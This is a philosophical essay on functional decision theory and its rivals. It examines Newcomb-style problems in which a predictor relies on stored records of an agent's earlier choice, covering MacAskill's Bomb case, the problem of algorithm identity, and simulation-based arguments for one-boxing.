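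The last step, from a similar choice to a trait, is easier to defend. MacAskill asks why it should matter whether a gene-like trait affects the box directly or someone looks at the trait and fills the box to match. He presumes that FDT would recommend one-boxing once such a person is involved. Vaniver denies this, because in the simplest graph the trait still comes before the decision, whoever looks at it. Stored answers support Vaniver's view. A clerk who understands nothing can pass on the result of yesterday's run, and that answer comes from f. A brilliant geneticist may have only the gene to go on, and then the answer doesn't come from f. FDT's advice therefore doesn't depend on how sophisticated the predictor is.

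That leaves the record of a similar choice as the real difficulty, and with it the question of what w is a probability of.

### Calculators with reversed signs

MacAskill's other objection implies that w may not be a probability of anything, because there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it puts a minus sign on every answer an ordinary calculator shows without one, and leaves it off the rest. If the sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the negative of every answer, and the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes and various ways to interpret them. So even when a predictor simulates the agent,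 FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another.

The same problem arises for a table in an unknown notation. The options for each of the four inputs can be listed so that f always picks the second. The predictor has a card with four rows, each marked with a circle or a cross. One mark means "first option" and the other means "second option", but nobody knows which. A card with four circles is a table of f if the circle means "second option", but it is wrong about f on every input if the circle means "first option". If each mark must mean the same thing in every row, 2 of the 16 possible cards can pass as tables of f (all circles or all crosses), whereas all 16 can if the meanings may change from row to row.

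If someone compiled the card by running f, the agent doesn't need the key to its marks. It only needs to know what each mark leads the predictor to do. Suppose the compiler drew a circle for "one-box" and a cross for "two-box", and the predictor fills box B when she sees a circle. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If she has the notation backwards and fills the box when she sees a cross, one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,001,000.

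A critic can also apply the objection to yesterday's machine and say that there is no fact about whether it ran f. But that machine was the agent's own procedure or an exact copy of it, so any interpretation that stays the same from one day to the next and makes today's deliberation a run of f also makes yesterday's a run of f. The objection is much stronger against the chance table, because only a choice of key could connect its marks with f.

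Some defenders of FDT reply that the two calculators needn't run the same algorithm, as long as both depend on the same sum. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary machine would show 5 and the foreign one −5. Demski questions whether FDT needs an objective fact. A Bayesian's starting probabilities aren't objective either, and an agent could treat its beliefs about what depends on f the same way. Two agents might then disagree about the record of a similar choice without either being mistaken. Demski concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

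### The 2026 exchange

Bentham's Bulldog restated MacAskill's charge in June 2026 and added a dilemma. FDT needs some measure of how much one algorithm's output would change if another's did. If the measure is correlation, FDT becomes a version of EDT that evaluates each choice from the agent's position before it had any evidence, and it one-boxes in the gene case. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because someone could add an algorithm that checks for the gene, and the clinic's file would count if a computer filled it in. If the measure is something other than correlation, Bentham's Bulldog sees no candidate that isn't arbitrary.

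The dilemma is a serious problem for the record of a similar choice, but less so for the slip. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT gives no answer when the predictor isn't running an exact simulation, but exempts algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated in a footnote. Yesterday's run on x* fits that exemption, and the rest of the chain from the run to box B is ordinary causation.

Bentham's Bulldog also finds it implausible that FDT's advice could depend on which of two perfectly correlated methods the predictor uses. Suppose the predictor has both a slip from yesterday's run and the clinic's file, and the two have always matched for every person. An FDT agent one-boxes if the predictor reads the slip and two-boxes if the predictor reads the file.

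This example is harder to construct than it looks, because the agent's input includes which record she will read. That makes two problems, and the slip for each has to come from a run on that problem. The FDT agent's slip reads "one-box" for the first and "two-box" for the second, but its gene is the same in both, so the slip and the file must disagree in one of them. The two records can agree every time only for agents that don't distinguish the problems, so an FDT agent shouldn't expect their perfect record of agreement to extend to its own case.

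Another puzzle in the post concerns someone who is psychologically identical to the agent until the moment of choice. The two seem to have run the same algorithm if and only if they choose alike. What the agent chooses would then determine whether an old record of that person's choice depends on the agent's choice. With a deterministic f, the puzzle can't arise for a record of a run on x*, because a different earlier choice must have come from something other than f or from an input other than x*.

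One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post answers the charge with Chalmers's account of implementation, on which the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. This is a reasonable answer for working copies of f. But on the same account, the slip and the replay don't run f, so a defender still has to trace them back to a run of f.

Another commenter proposes that two systems match if knowing one's output helps someone work out the other's. The reversed calculators pass this test. The commenter admits that it only works for programs that are hard enough to run for the help to be noticeable, which rules out sums like 2 + 2. But this condition always holds for an agent looking for copies of itself, because it doesn't yet know what it will choose.

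The commenter means the test to be about proof, not statistics. Taken literally, it would admit too much, since learning its own choice would also help an agent guess its genes. In the example, one twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their programs are in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. If the first twin's program ends with "cooperate", a complete list of steps led there. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout that list and translating the letters gives a valid list of steps for the other twin, which also ends with "cooperate". Each twin can therefore prove that they will choose alike without knowing what either will choose.

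A replay stores such a list of steps. If the predictor's copy were in a foreign code, the agent could use the translation rule to prove that the replay ends with the counterpart of the agent's own answer. No such proof exists for the chance table unless someone adds the match as a premise. The test then comes close to the view that dependence is whatever the agent can prove, and it shares that view's difficulties.

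### Matching instead of defining

Pragmatic FDT, which has an agent look for parts of the world that match its own decision process, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. Let φ be a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs. A process g matches f if

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that φ covers. For the two calculators, φ leaves the question unchanged and flips the sign of the answer. It may cover only a few inputs, and it may ignore physical details that don't matter to the choice.

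The match also has to be exploitable, meaning that the agent can see how to gain by changing its own outputs. This requirement is meant to deal with MacAskill's worry that if some part of the US economy happened to match f under some mapping, an FDT agent choosing between boxes would have to imagine a different economy as well. Under pragmatic FDT, the agent can ignore this possibility until someone finds such a match and a way to profit from it. The approach also accepts that its advice will change along a series of predictors, perhaps more than once, because usable matches appear and disappear.

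Requiring a match under some relabelling rules out very little for an output record, though. A slip records the output for only one input, so any mark on any piece of paper would match f(x*) under some relabelling. The result then depends entirely on the separate test of whether a match is real, which the slip passes and the gene fails.

That test is an improvement because it replaces a question about an impossible output of f with one that an experiment can answer. But the experiment compares different agents, so it can't show what would have been on the slip if this agent's f had returned something else. Anyone who thinks FDT needs that fact will not be satisfied.

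### Whether an impossible supposition has definite consequences

An agent that knows its own program and elementary arithmetic is certain of facts that entail f(x*) = one-box. Suppose it imagines that f(x*) = two-box while remaining certain of the arithmetic. Schwarz argues that its probabilities are then incoherent, because it is certain of the premises but not of what they entail. It is unclear what an expected value based on those probabilities would mean.

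Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents never face this problem. "The agent's decision algorithm" can name one particular function or describe whichever function the agent has, much as "the mayor" can mean a certain person or whoever holds the office. On the second reading, supposing that the algorithm returns "two-box" means supposing that the agent has a different algorithm, which is possible. Most people don't know what their decision algorithm is, so they have little use for the first reading. Kocurek makes an exception for agents that are certain which function they run and stay certain whatever they suppose it to return, as an AI that can read its own source code might.

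This is close to Schwarz's proposal that the agent suppose it were a different kind of agent. Neither author discusses stored answers, where the result depends on how long the agent supposes it has had the other algorithm. If it supposes it acquired the algorithm only this morning, the slip still reads "one-box", and the agent should take both boxes. A change this morning leaves more of the actual past in place than a change before yesterday's run, and many theories of counterfactuals count that in its favour. To reach FDT's answer, the agent has to suppose that it has been a different kind of agent all along.

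Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for agents that can't avoid the impossible supposition, and lists several existing accounts of reasoning from impossible suppositions. The one Kocurek develops treats the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. For example, an agent might use "not" in a non-standard way while the theorist describing it keeps to standard logic. In the theorist's terms, the agent's probabilities can still satisfy the ordinary rules, which answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. The account doesn't fully settle what follows from the supposition because, as Kocurek admits, the words can be reinterpreted in a vast number of ways, and context determines which are reasonable.

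The agent still has to choose between leaving the marks on the card of circles and crosses as they are and letting them change with f, and arithmetic doesn't settle which. If the card is a compiled table, its history is a reason to let them change, because "f" names whatever the agent's procedure computes, and the compiler ran that procedure. There is no such reason if the marks were made by throwing dice.

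## What changes once the agent has read the record

In every case so far, the agent knew about the record but chose without looking at it. Suppose someone shows the agent the slip of paper first. The agent then learns what is in box B, and its input also changes, because an input includes everything the agent has observed. After reading the slip, the agent is therefore answering a slightly different question from the one it answered in yesterday's run.

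### Four situations

If the slip stays unread, nothing changes. The agent's input is still x*, and the slip still depends on f(x*).

The agent might instead have read its answer to a different input, such as the compiled table's row for the twin, which reads "cooperate", but not the row for x*. Its input is now x* plus what it read, so strictly the row for x* gives f's answer to a neighbouring input. This makes no difference if f ignores the twin when it chooses between boxes. But having read the twin's row makes Schwarz's question more pressing, which is whether f's other answers stay fixed when the agent supposes a different answer to x*. If the answer about the twin would change too, the agent has to contradict what it has just read. If each input has its own variable, the twin's row stays fixed and there is no conflict.

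Reading the slip for x* itself has a larger effect. The agent's input is now x1, which is x* together with the sight of a slip that reads "one-box". The slip correctly reports f(x*), so box B is full, but nobody ran f on x1 yesterday. Two-boxing now sets f(x1), which was not used to make the slip, so the agent leaves with $1,001,000. CDT, EDT and FDT all support two-boxing here, as long as f(x1) can differ from f(x*).

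For a record to concern the agent's present input, its maker has to run f on an input that already contains the record. She could write "one-box" on a slip, run f on x1, and keep the slip only if f one-boxes. She could also try a slip that reads "two-box", which gives the input x2. Whether either slip is true depends on how f responds to reading it:

| f's choice after reading "one-box" (x1) | f's choice after reading "two-box" (x2) | Slips that would be true |
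|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | "one-box" |
| two-box | two-box | "two-box" |
| one-box | two-box | either |
| two-box | one-box | neither |

The agent in the last row does the opposite of whatever it reads. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* describes a machine of this kind, which receives a prediction of whether it will output 0 or 1 and outputs the other. Such a machine can be deterministic. A predictor can know exactly what the agent will do, but nobody can show the agent a true record of what it will do. With the agent in the third row, either slip comes true if the agent reads it, so whoever writes the slip decides what the agent chooses.

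Yudkowsky gives an example where even a partial record causes trouble. An agent must pick red or green and learns that a simulation of it, given this same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour it chooses, it can infer that the other was better. He thinks this problem should stay unsolvable.

In the remaining situation, the agent reads a record that it made before an engineer changed its program. The input has changed, but so has f, so reading the record only gives the agent evidence about box B, as a stranger's record would. (An agent whose remembered choices differ from what its present f would return also fails Kosoy and Appel's real-memory condition.)

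### The note beside the bomb

MacAskill's sharpest argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* concerns an agent that has read a record of its own answer. The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Taking Left is free, but if it holds a bomb, the agent will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. The agent finds a bomb in Left and a note in which she explains that she predicted Right. Nobody else remains in the universe, so the choice can't affect the agent's reputation or any later prediction.

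If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, as one commenter on the *Critique* points out. The note must then be one of the rare mistakes, and the real agent, which has a different input, should take Right even under UDT. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note, so that the note reports f's answer to the real agent's present input.

Let U be the dollar value that the agent puts on not burning to death. Before it has seen anything, it can compare two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb and the note:

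- Take Left. The predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent burns only if she errs, so the expected cost is U × 10^-24.
- Take Right. The predictor almost always foresees this too, and the agent pays $100.

Left is the cheaper policy if U, the value the agent places on its life, is below about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If the agent values its life at $10 billion, the Left policy has an expected cost of a hundred-trillionth of a dollar.

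Once the agent has read the note, Left means certain death and Right means losing $100. The agent should take Right under CDT and EDT but Left under FDT, because under FDT it still makes the calculation it would have made before looking.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each action would yield to take the action with the highest payoff. He expects the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of such things, and replies that a version for near-certainty would support his argument equally well.

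Defenders of Left reject Guaranteed Payoffs and cite cases against it. An agent that pays the driver after reaching the city violates the principle. In Vaniver's example, a reliable predictor bets $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. If the predictor loses, she pays only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay once it sees that it has lost, so it never collects when it wins.

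Demski compares an agent that regrets its policy on seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one and complains after the dice have fallen. Demski thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents get into it, and judge them by how they fare in that whole process. Over the whole process, agents that take Left almost never meet a bomb.

The gambler is an imperfect comparison, because he can't withdraw his bet, while the agent can still walk away for $100. Schwarz makes a similar point about someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. This person has already received a threat, so he can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, even if people who refuse to pay seldom receive threats. Schwarz also says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

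Both sides can accept both calculations. MacAskill would evaluate dispositions and acts separately, and on that approach it can be best to be someone who would take Left even though taking Left is the wrong act. An agent that could bind itself in advance would have good reason to do so. The two sides disagree about whether an agent that never bound itself should act as if it had.

Another commenter suspects that the tiny probability and the horrible death distort people's judgement, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the Left policy costs $10 on average and the Right policy costs $99. The Right policy averages $99 rather than $100 because when the predictor wrongly predicts Left, the agent finds no fine there and takes Left for free. An agent who sees the fine would still save $900 by taking Right, so the disagreement remains, but taking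 Left no longer looks mad.

The original case also requires more trust in the predictor than a real agent should have. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the predictor is a fraud who leaves the same bomb and note for everyone. The Left policy then costs about U × 10^-6, so Right is the better policy for anyone who values their life at more than about $100 million. The better policy changes because the fraud's note doesn't depend on f, not because the agent treats evidence differently.

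### Making situations inconsistent

Soares replies to this kind of worry in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited correspondence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Soares's view, choosing always works by making some possibilities inconsistent. If an agent is built to prefer $100 to $1, a world in which it takes the $1 is inconsistent. An agent that refuses to give in to accurate predictors can rule out a world in which they threaten it in the same way.

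In his main example, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. She sends the agent a letter saying that she has sent it if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and the agent won't pay.

An EDT agent pays, because once it has the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites. Soares has the agent reason without updating on the fact that the letter came. Let p be the probability of termites. If f returns "refuse", the letter arrives only when there are termites, and the expected loss is

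p × $1,000,000

If f returns "pay", the letter arrives only when there are none, and the expected loss is

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Paying affects when the letter arrives but gets rid of no termites, so the agent should refuse.

The letter is an easy test for Soares, because a CDT agent also refuses, even after fully accounting for the letter's arrival. Bomb is a harder test. Its predictor can err, so taking Left makes the agent's situation extremely rare but not inconsistent.

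Chris_Leong objects that nobody can literally make their present situation inconsistent, since they are in it. Leong instead talks about inputs that represent situations. A predictor can work out what f returns on an input that describes a bomb and a note, and if the answer is "Left", she won't plant the bomb. This rescues the idea behind Soares's reply, but it also shows that the benefit comes from the predictor's earlier decision, which doesn't help an agent already looking at a bomb.

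### Letting the observation change

When an agent supposes that its output is different, it must also decide what to suppose about the things it has already seen. Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) raised a difficulty with how TDT, a forerunner of FDT, handles this.

The difficulty arises when an observation depends on both the agent's choice and something else. Suppose a transparent box holds $1,000,000 if exactly one of two statements is true. One is that a simulation of the agent made a certain choice, and the other is an unrelated mathematical statement, E. The agent sees the money. If it then supposes that it chooses differently but still sees the money, it has to conclude that E would have had a different truth value, so its choice would seem to control an unrelated mathematical fact.

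In the discussion of this problem, Yudkowsky suggested that an agent can observe something its decision has already controlled only if other facts combined with that decision to produce it. The money results from the simulated choice and E together, so the graph should have an arrow from each to the box. Supposing a different choice then changes the box's contents but not E, and the agent accepts that it would have seen something else.

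The slip fits this pattern, although Yudkowsky doesn't discuss it. Its wording depends on f's output and the clerk's accuracy. If the agent reads "one-box" and supposes that f returns "two-box", it can keep the clerk accurate, in which case the slip would have read "two-box" and box B would have been empty. Or it can keep the wording and suppose that the clerk made a mistake, in which case box B is full and two-boxing wins. Yudkowsky's rule requires the agent to keep the clerk accurate.

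The rule also gives a reason to exclude the chance table. Yudkowsky imagines hearing that he makes the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma as "Agent X", which turns out to be a piece of paper with "defect" written on it. Someone found the match by comparing his output with the paper, so the report of a match depends on both. If he had cooperated, the report would have been different, but the paper would have been the same. Anyone who announces that the dice have matched f must also have compared the two, so supposing a different f(x*) changes the announcement but not the dice. If someone proves that two programs return the same output without finding out what it is, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent can treat both outputs as its own.

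Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc. It treats mathematical facts that an agent works out differently from those it observes, and one objection in the same discussion was that the two are hard to distinguish. When a computer proves a theorem and prints the result, the reader observes a fact that the computer worked out. The same doubt applies to a box that someone filled after running f.

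### Erasing information first

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts a million dollars in box B if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million can deduce that it will take only box B, so it has no other option consistent with what it knows. Chris_Leong proposes that the agent forget some of what it knows before it compares its options, so that it never has to suppose anything impossible.

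Leong has the agent erase its knowledge that the box is full and anything it knows about its choice. This leaves two consistent stories. In one, an agent sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, an agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. Comparing them favours one-boxing and involves no false mathematics.

It is hard to know how much to erase. In one of Leong's examples, one-boxers later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. An agent that erases everything about how it decides can no longer predict what it would pick later, so it can't value one-boxing or two-boxing. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all the choices at once. A commenter objects that the method still has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the original problem.

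In Bomb, Left is the better policy if the agent erases the bomb and the note, but the agent should take Right if it keeps them. Leong's reason for erasing is that only one option would otherwise be consistent, but in Bomb both options already are, because the predictor can err. Taken literally, the proposal implies that the agent should take Right if the predictor errs once in 10^24 cases and Left if she never errs. Leong doesn't discuss Bomb and might prefer to erase the note in both versions, but that would need a different reason.

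### Foreknowledge and the order of reasoning

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022) defends CDT for agents that know something about the results of their choices. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge that the future event itself causes, such as knowledge from an oracle who can see what will happen. By this definition, reading yesterday's slip gives the agent no foreknowledge, because yesterday's run, not today's choice, caused the slip. But several of Gallow's arguments also apply to knowledge from a record like the slip.

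In one case, an oracle tells an agent that it will take $1 when it could have $100. Gallow holds that it should take the $100. Knowing what one will do doesn't make it inevitable, and such knowledge may not survive deliberation. Knowing that one will sleep through an important meeting, for example, is no reason to stay in bed. As the agent watches itself reach for the $100, it should become confident that the oracle was wrong or that it misremembered her words. If it instead kept "I will take the $1" as a fixed premise, it could prove anything about taking the $100, as with spurious proofs. The agent should likewise treat a record of its answer to its present input as evidence about a choice it still has to make.

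Gallow also advises agents to imagine a friend in their position and to consider the choice with better information than the friend has. Someone who can look inside both boxes in Newcomb's problem will always see that the friend would get $1,000 more by taking both, and someone who can see the bomb will want the friend to take Right. This supports CDT only for those who already think the choice should be judged after looking. A defender of FDT will say that the better-informed observer has updated on the fact in dispute.

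Gallow's discussion is most useful for read records where it covers the order in which an agent updates on its evidence and supposes an act. In Gallow's version of CDT, the agent updates first and then asks what each act would bring about. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock reverses the order. Suppose the agent and its sister each have a Christmas present, and one contains a toy and the other coal. An oracle reports that the toy will be in whichever present the agent puts a sticker on. Gallow's agent reasons that a sticker can't move a toy, so it has an even chance of the toy either way. Hitchcock's agent first supposes that it puts the sticker on its own present, then updates on the oracle's report, and concludes that it is certain to get the toy.

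The two orders can give different results only when the evidence lies downstream of the choice. For a CDT agent, the note in Bomb doesn't lie downstream, because the predictor wrote it long ago, so both orders lead to Right. On FDT's graph, however, the note lies downstream of f's output. An FDT agent that reads a record of f at its present input is therefore in the same formal position as a CDT agent with foreknowledge, however old the record is. Gallow doesn't discuss FDT, but combining the two gives three ways to handle the note:

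| What the agent does | Expected cost of Left | Expected cost of Right | Which box it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposes an output of f and never updates on the note | U × 10^-24 | about $100 | Left |
| Supposes an output of f, then updates on the note | U | $100 | Right |
| Updates on the note, then supposes an output of f | depends on what it expected to do | about $100 | unstable |

In the last row, the agent's preferred choice depends on what it expects to do. If the agent thought it was equally likely to take either box, the note is almost certainly a correct prediction of "Right". Had f returned "Left", the predictor would have foreseen that too and planted no bomb, so Left looks safe. But once the agent is sure it will take Left, the note must be a mistake. The bomb would then still be there if f returned "Left", so the agent switches to Right. That makes the note look correct again,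 and Left looks safe once more. CDT has the same kind of instability in Death in Damascus, and Gallow counts it as a fault in the theory.

An agent can therefore accept that the note depends on f and still take Right, if it supposes first and updates on the note afterwards. To take Left consistently, it must not update on the note at all.

### When the disagreement is about updating

An agent that chooses a policy by its starting beliefs, without updating, still acts on what it sees. MacAskill objects that such an agent would choose an avocado sandwich because it used to expect to prefer avocado, even after tasting both and learning that it prefers hummus. Demski replies that a policy can assign a different choice to each state of information, and the best policy takes whichever sandwich the agent has found it likes. Agents that update and agents that choose policies act differently only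 when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else. Predictors create such links, which are absent in the sandwich case.

Decision theories can disagree about whether the slip depends on the agent's choice and about how to treat the observation of its contents. While the slip is unread, the agent has no contents to update on, so CDT and FDT differ only over the dependence. Suppose the agent has read "one-box", and the predictor made the slip by running f on an input that included this observation. EDT recommended one-boxing while the slip was unread, but now recommends two-boxing because the agent already knows that the box is full. FDT still recommends one-boxing. EDT and FDT differ here only over how to treat the observation, while CDT and FDT differ over both the observation and the dependence.

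Under FDT, updating on a record makes no difference if the agent knows that f did not help produce it, as with the chance table or a forged slip. In these cases, the agent should two-box whether or not it has read the record. The dispute over updating arises only when f, evaluated at the agent's present input, helped produce the record.

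## Whether the agent could itself be a replay

An agent that hasn't read the slip has the same information as yesterday's run had, so it can't tell which of the two it is. It may be about to open the boxes or to determine what the clerk writes down. Several authors have used this uncertainty to argue that even a CDT agent should take one box.

### An agent that may be the simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, set out the argument for a predictor who simulates the agent before filling the boxes. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill box B, which makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer. If it is the real agent, one-boxing gives up $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is

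0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and each step is ordinary causation. The chances needn't be even, since one-boxing wins whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

Under FDT the gain is $999,000, exactly twice the gain under the simulation argument. Cooper and colleagues note that the agent in the simulation argument influences either the prediction or the physical choice, while an FDT agent influences both.

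The probabilities are harder to assign when there may be no simulation. If the predictor tosses a coin, simulating the agent on tails and filling the box at random on heads, she is right 75% of the time. "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at one half, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" assign probability in proportion to the expected number of copies of the agent in each position, which makes that chance 1/3. One-boxing then gains $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder. The thirder's gain, unlike the halfer's, equals FDT's figure of $499,000 when multiplied by 1.5, the average number of copies.

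More generally, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, a CDT agent that reasons like a thirder can always accept the policy that is best in advance. It may also accept worse ones.

### Records made by an earlier run

Cooper and colleagues don't discuss stored answers, but their argument extends to derived artifacts even if nobody could be inside one, because the agent only has to suspect that it is the run that produced the artifact.

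| What the predictor consults | Where the agent might be, other than in front of the boxes |
|---|---|
| Fresh run of f on x* | in the fresh run |
| Compiled table | in yesterday's run on x* |
| Output record for x* | in yesterday's run on x* |
| Replay of the run on x* | in yesterday's run, or possibly in the replay |
| Chance table | nowhere |

If the agent is yesterday's run, one-boxing causes the clerk to write "one-box" on the slip, which later causes the predictor to fill the box. If the agent has an even chance of being that run, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is again $499,500. With the chance table, there is no other run that the agent could be, so a CDT agent should take both boxes.

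The agent could also be in the replay, which adds a third possible place. An agent there couldn't discover where it was, because the stored states include every thought that yesterday's run had on the subject. Its deliberation would have no effect, because the stored states determine what is displayed, so being in the replay favours neither option. If the three places are equally likely, one-boxing still has an expected gain of $333,000 over two-boxing, though the gain would be larger without the possibility of being in the replay.

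The agent's chance of being in the replay should be a third if the right activity is enough for a mind, and zero if it isn't. Maudlin's Olympia is about the same dispute. If Kosoy is right that the number of copies has no meaning, the chance may have no correct value. The agent should one-box in all three cases.

The argument fails if the agent can tell that it isn't yesterday's run, for example from a calendar on the wall. A CDT agent then goes back to taking both boxes, even if f ignores the date and the slip is still certain to match its choice. Cooper and colleagues mention the same problem with twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Most records come from runs with a different date, so a CDT agent could seldom use this argument in practice.

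### The probability of being a slip of paper

To get round this, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything it expects to act exactly as it does, whether or not anybody simulated it. Taken literally, this would include the slip of paper and, once the agent had learned of the match, the chance table. The CDT agent would then one-box in the chance-table case, as an EDT agent does.

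Their general method weights each thing that depends on the agent by how strongly its behaviour changes with the agent's policy. The agent's probability of being that thing is proportional to the thing's weight times how often it is expected to act. For the clerk who copies yesterday's answer 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, if the slip has a weight of 0.8 and the live agent a weight of 1, the agent has a 4/9 chance of being the slip, and one-boxing gains about $443,900.

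But the weights aren't unique. The agent could also give the slip a weight of 1 and suppose that, if it is the slip, its choice comes out reversed 10% of the time. The chance of being the slip is then 1/2, and the gain is $399,500. Multiplying each gain by its total weight, 1.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, gives $799,000, which is FDT's figure for this clerk. Cooper and colleagues prove that the choice of weights never affects which policies a CDT agent can accept. The 4/9 therefore seems to be one of several ways to divide a total that the dependence has already fixed, rather than a discovery about where the agent is.

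### Leong and Demski on what counts as a location

In an online exchange, Chris Leong and Abram Demski disagreed about whether everything that depends on an agent's choice is somewhere the agent might be. Leong wanted to separate the question of what depends on the choice from the question of where the agent might be. A predictor might work out what a person will do from high-level facts about them, without running a simulation detailed enough to be conscious. The prediction would depend logically on the person's choice, but the person could not be inside it. Leong preferred a theory that takes a list of conscious beings as an input, so that people with different views of consciousness could all use it.

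Demski was willing to count any equally accurate way of predicting an agent as equally an instance of that agent. A decision theory already needs an account of what depends on the agent's choice, and Demski thought it simpler to use the same account for where the agent might be. Demski also compared a robot that assigns a probability to being each instance with one that cares about each instance to some degree. If both robots run equivalent code, they differ only in the programmer's comments. Leong replied that simplicity doesn't justify a theory that gives implausible results, and that Demski's approach also assumes a theory of consciousness that Leong called naive functionalism.

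Leong illustrates an implausible result with a box that can only ever give one output. Suppose a reliable source tells an agent that the box's output will match the agent's choice, and tells the same thing to someone facing a quite different problem. If this link were enough for the box to have the agent's experiences, the box would be having two people's experiences at once.

Demski answered with the weaker claim that anything linked to the agent has the agent somewhere in its computation, if its past counts as part of that computation. A transcript of a conversation contains the speaker in this sense, because someone had to say the words, but the transcript isn't conscious. If a predictor simulated the agent and then picked a box to match, the choice of box contains the instance of the agent.

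Leong then proposed an intermediary who vouches for the predictor, so that the agent never sees how the predictor picked the box. Demski made this harder with a case in which such a predictor reports that the way the agent is about to turn its head corresponds to the orbit of some asteroid. Demski suspected that the predictor would have chosen the asteroid, or the formula connecting it to the head movement, after predicting the agent. But Demski found the case difficult and was far from certain of the whole view.

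The weaker claim fits stored answers much better. It places the agent in yesterday's run, not in the slip, and gives no reason to look for the agent in the chance table. But accepting it means accepting Leong's main point, since the slip depends on the choice even though the agent could not be located there.

Leong also objected that one simulation can predict any number of identical players, which makes the chance of being the simulation very small. Demski replied that a small chance is enough. 100 predictors could likewise use a single slip. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 100 players or the run that produced the slip has a 1/101 chance of being that run, but one-boxing as that run would fill 100 boxes. If the agent cares about all the players' winnings, one-boxing has an expected gain of about $989,000 over two-boxing.

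### Knowing that one is conscious

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the first step of the simulation argument because we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious. The agent knows that it is conscious, so it knows that it isn't the simulation. A commenter replies that an agent able to notice this would differ from its simulation in a way that influences its decisions, so the simulation would predict them poorly.

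The reply works against an agent that acts on what it notices. Suppose the agent reasons that it is conscious, so it must be the real one and should take both boxes. An accurate simulation has to reach the same choice. If it does so by the same steps, it also falsely registers "I am conscious" and outputs "two-box", so the predictor leaves box B empty.

Bentham's Bulldog can answer that the real agent was still right about where it was, and that there was nobody in the simulation to be wrong. That seems correct, given the stipulation. But the agent leaves with $1,000, and knowing its location did not weaken the link between its choice and the prediction. The same applies to a replay. If yesterday's run concluded that it was conscious, the stored states include that conclusion, whether or not anyone has the thought when the machine plays them back.

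### One live run and nine replays

Suppose an agent decides whether to accept a bet while someone records every internal state of the run. A machine then replays the recording nine times. Only the live run moves money, and accepting gains $4. If the agent thinks it might be in any of the ten runs, its expected gain from accepting is $4 times its chance of being live. At one in ten, that is 40 cents, and the bet is worth taking if that chance is above zero.

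Now let the machine also pay out on what each replay displays. Accepting wins $3 on the live run and loses $1 on each replay, while refusing pays nothing. The total from accepting is

3 − 9 = −6

so the agent should refuse. The calculation uses only the fact that if f returned "accept", the live run would accept and the machine would display "accept" nine times. It needs no view on whether anyone is in the replays. An agent that is sure it is live refuses because accepting loses $6. One that thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the ten expects to lose 60 cents, and refuses as well.

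CDT gives the same answer, because the live run causes the recording. The theories disagree if the recording was made yesterday, in a trial run that used the same input and moved no money itself. A CDT agent that is sure it is live treats the nine losses as already settled, so it accepts in order to win $3. An FDT agent still counts all ten payments and refuses.

A CDT agent that is unsure whether it is the trial run or a replay has to avoid counting the losses twice. The store determines what each replay displays, so the losses should count only against the trial run, where accepting causes all nine losses of $1. If the agent also charges itself $1 for each replay it might be, the total comes to $18. This could change its choice. With a prize of $12 on the live run, accepting yields $3, but the double count makes it a loss of $6.

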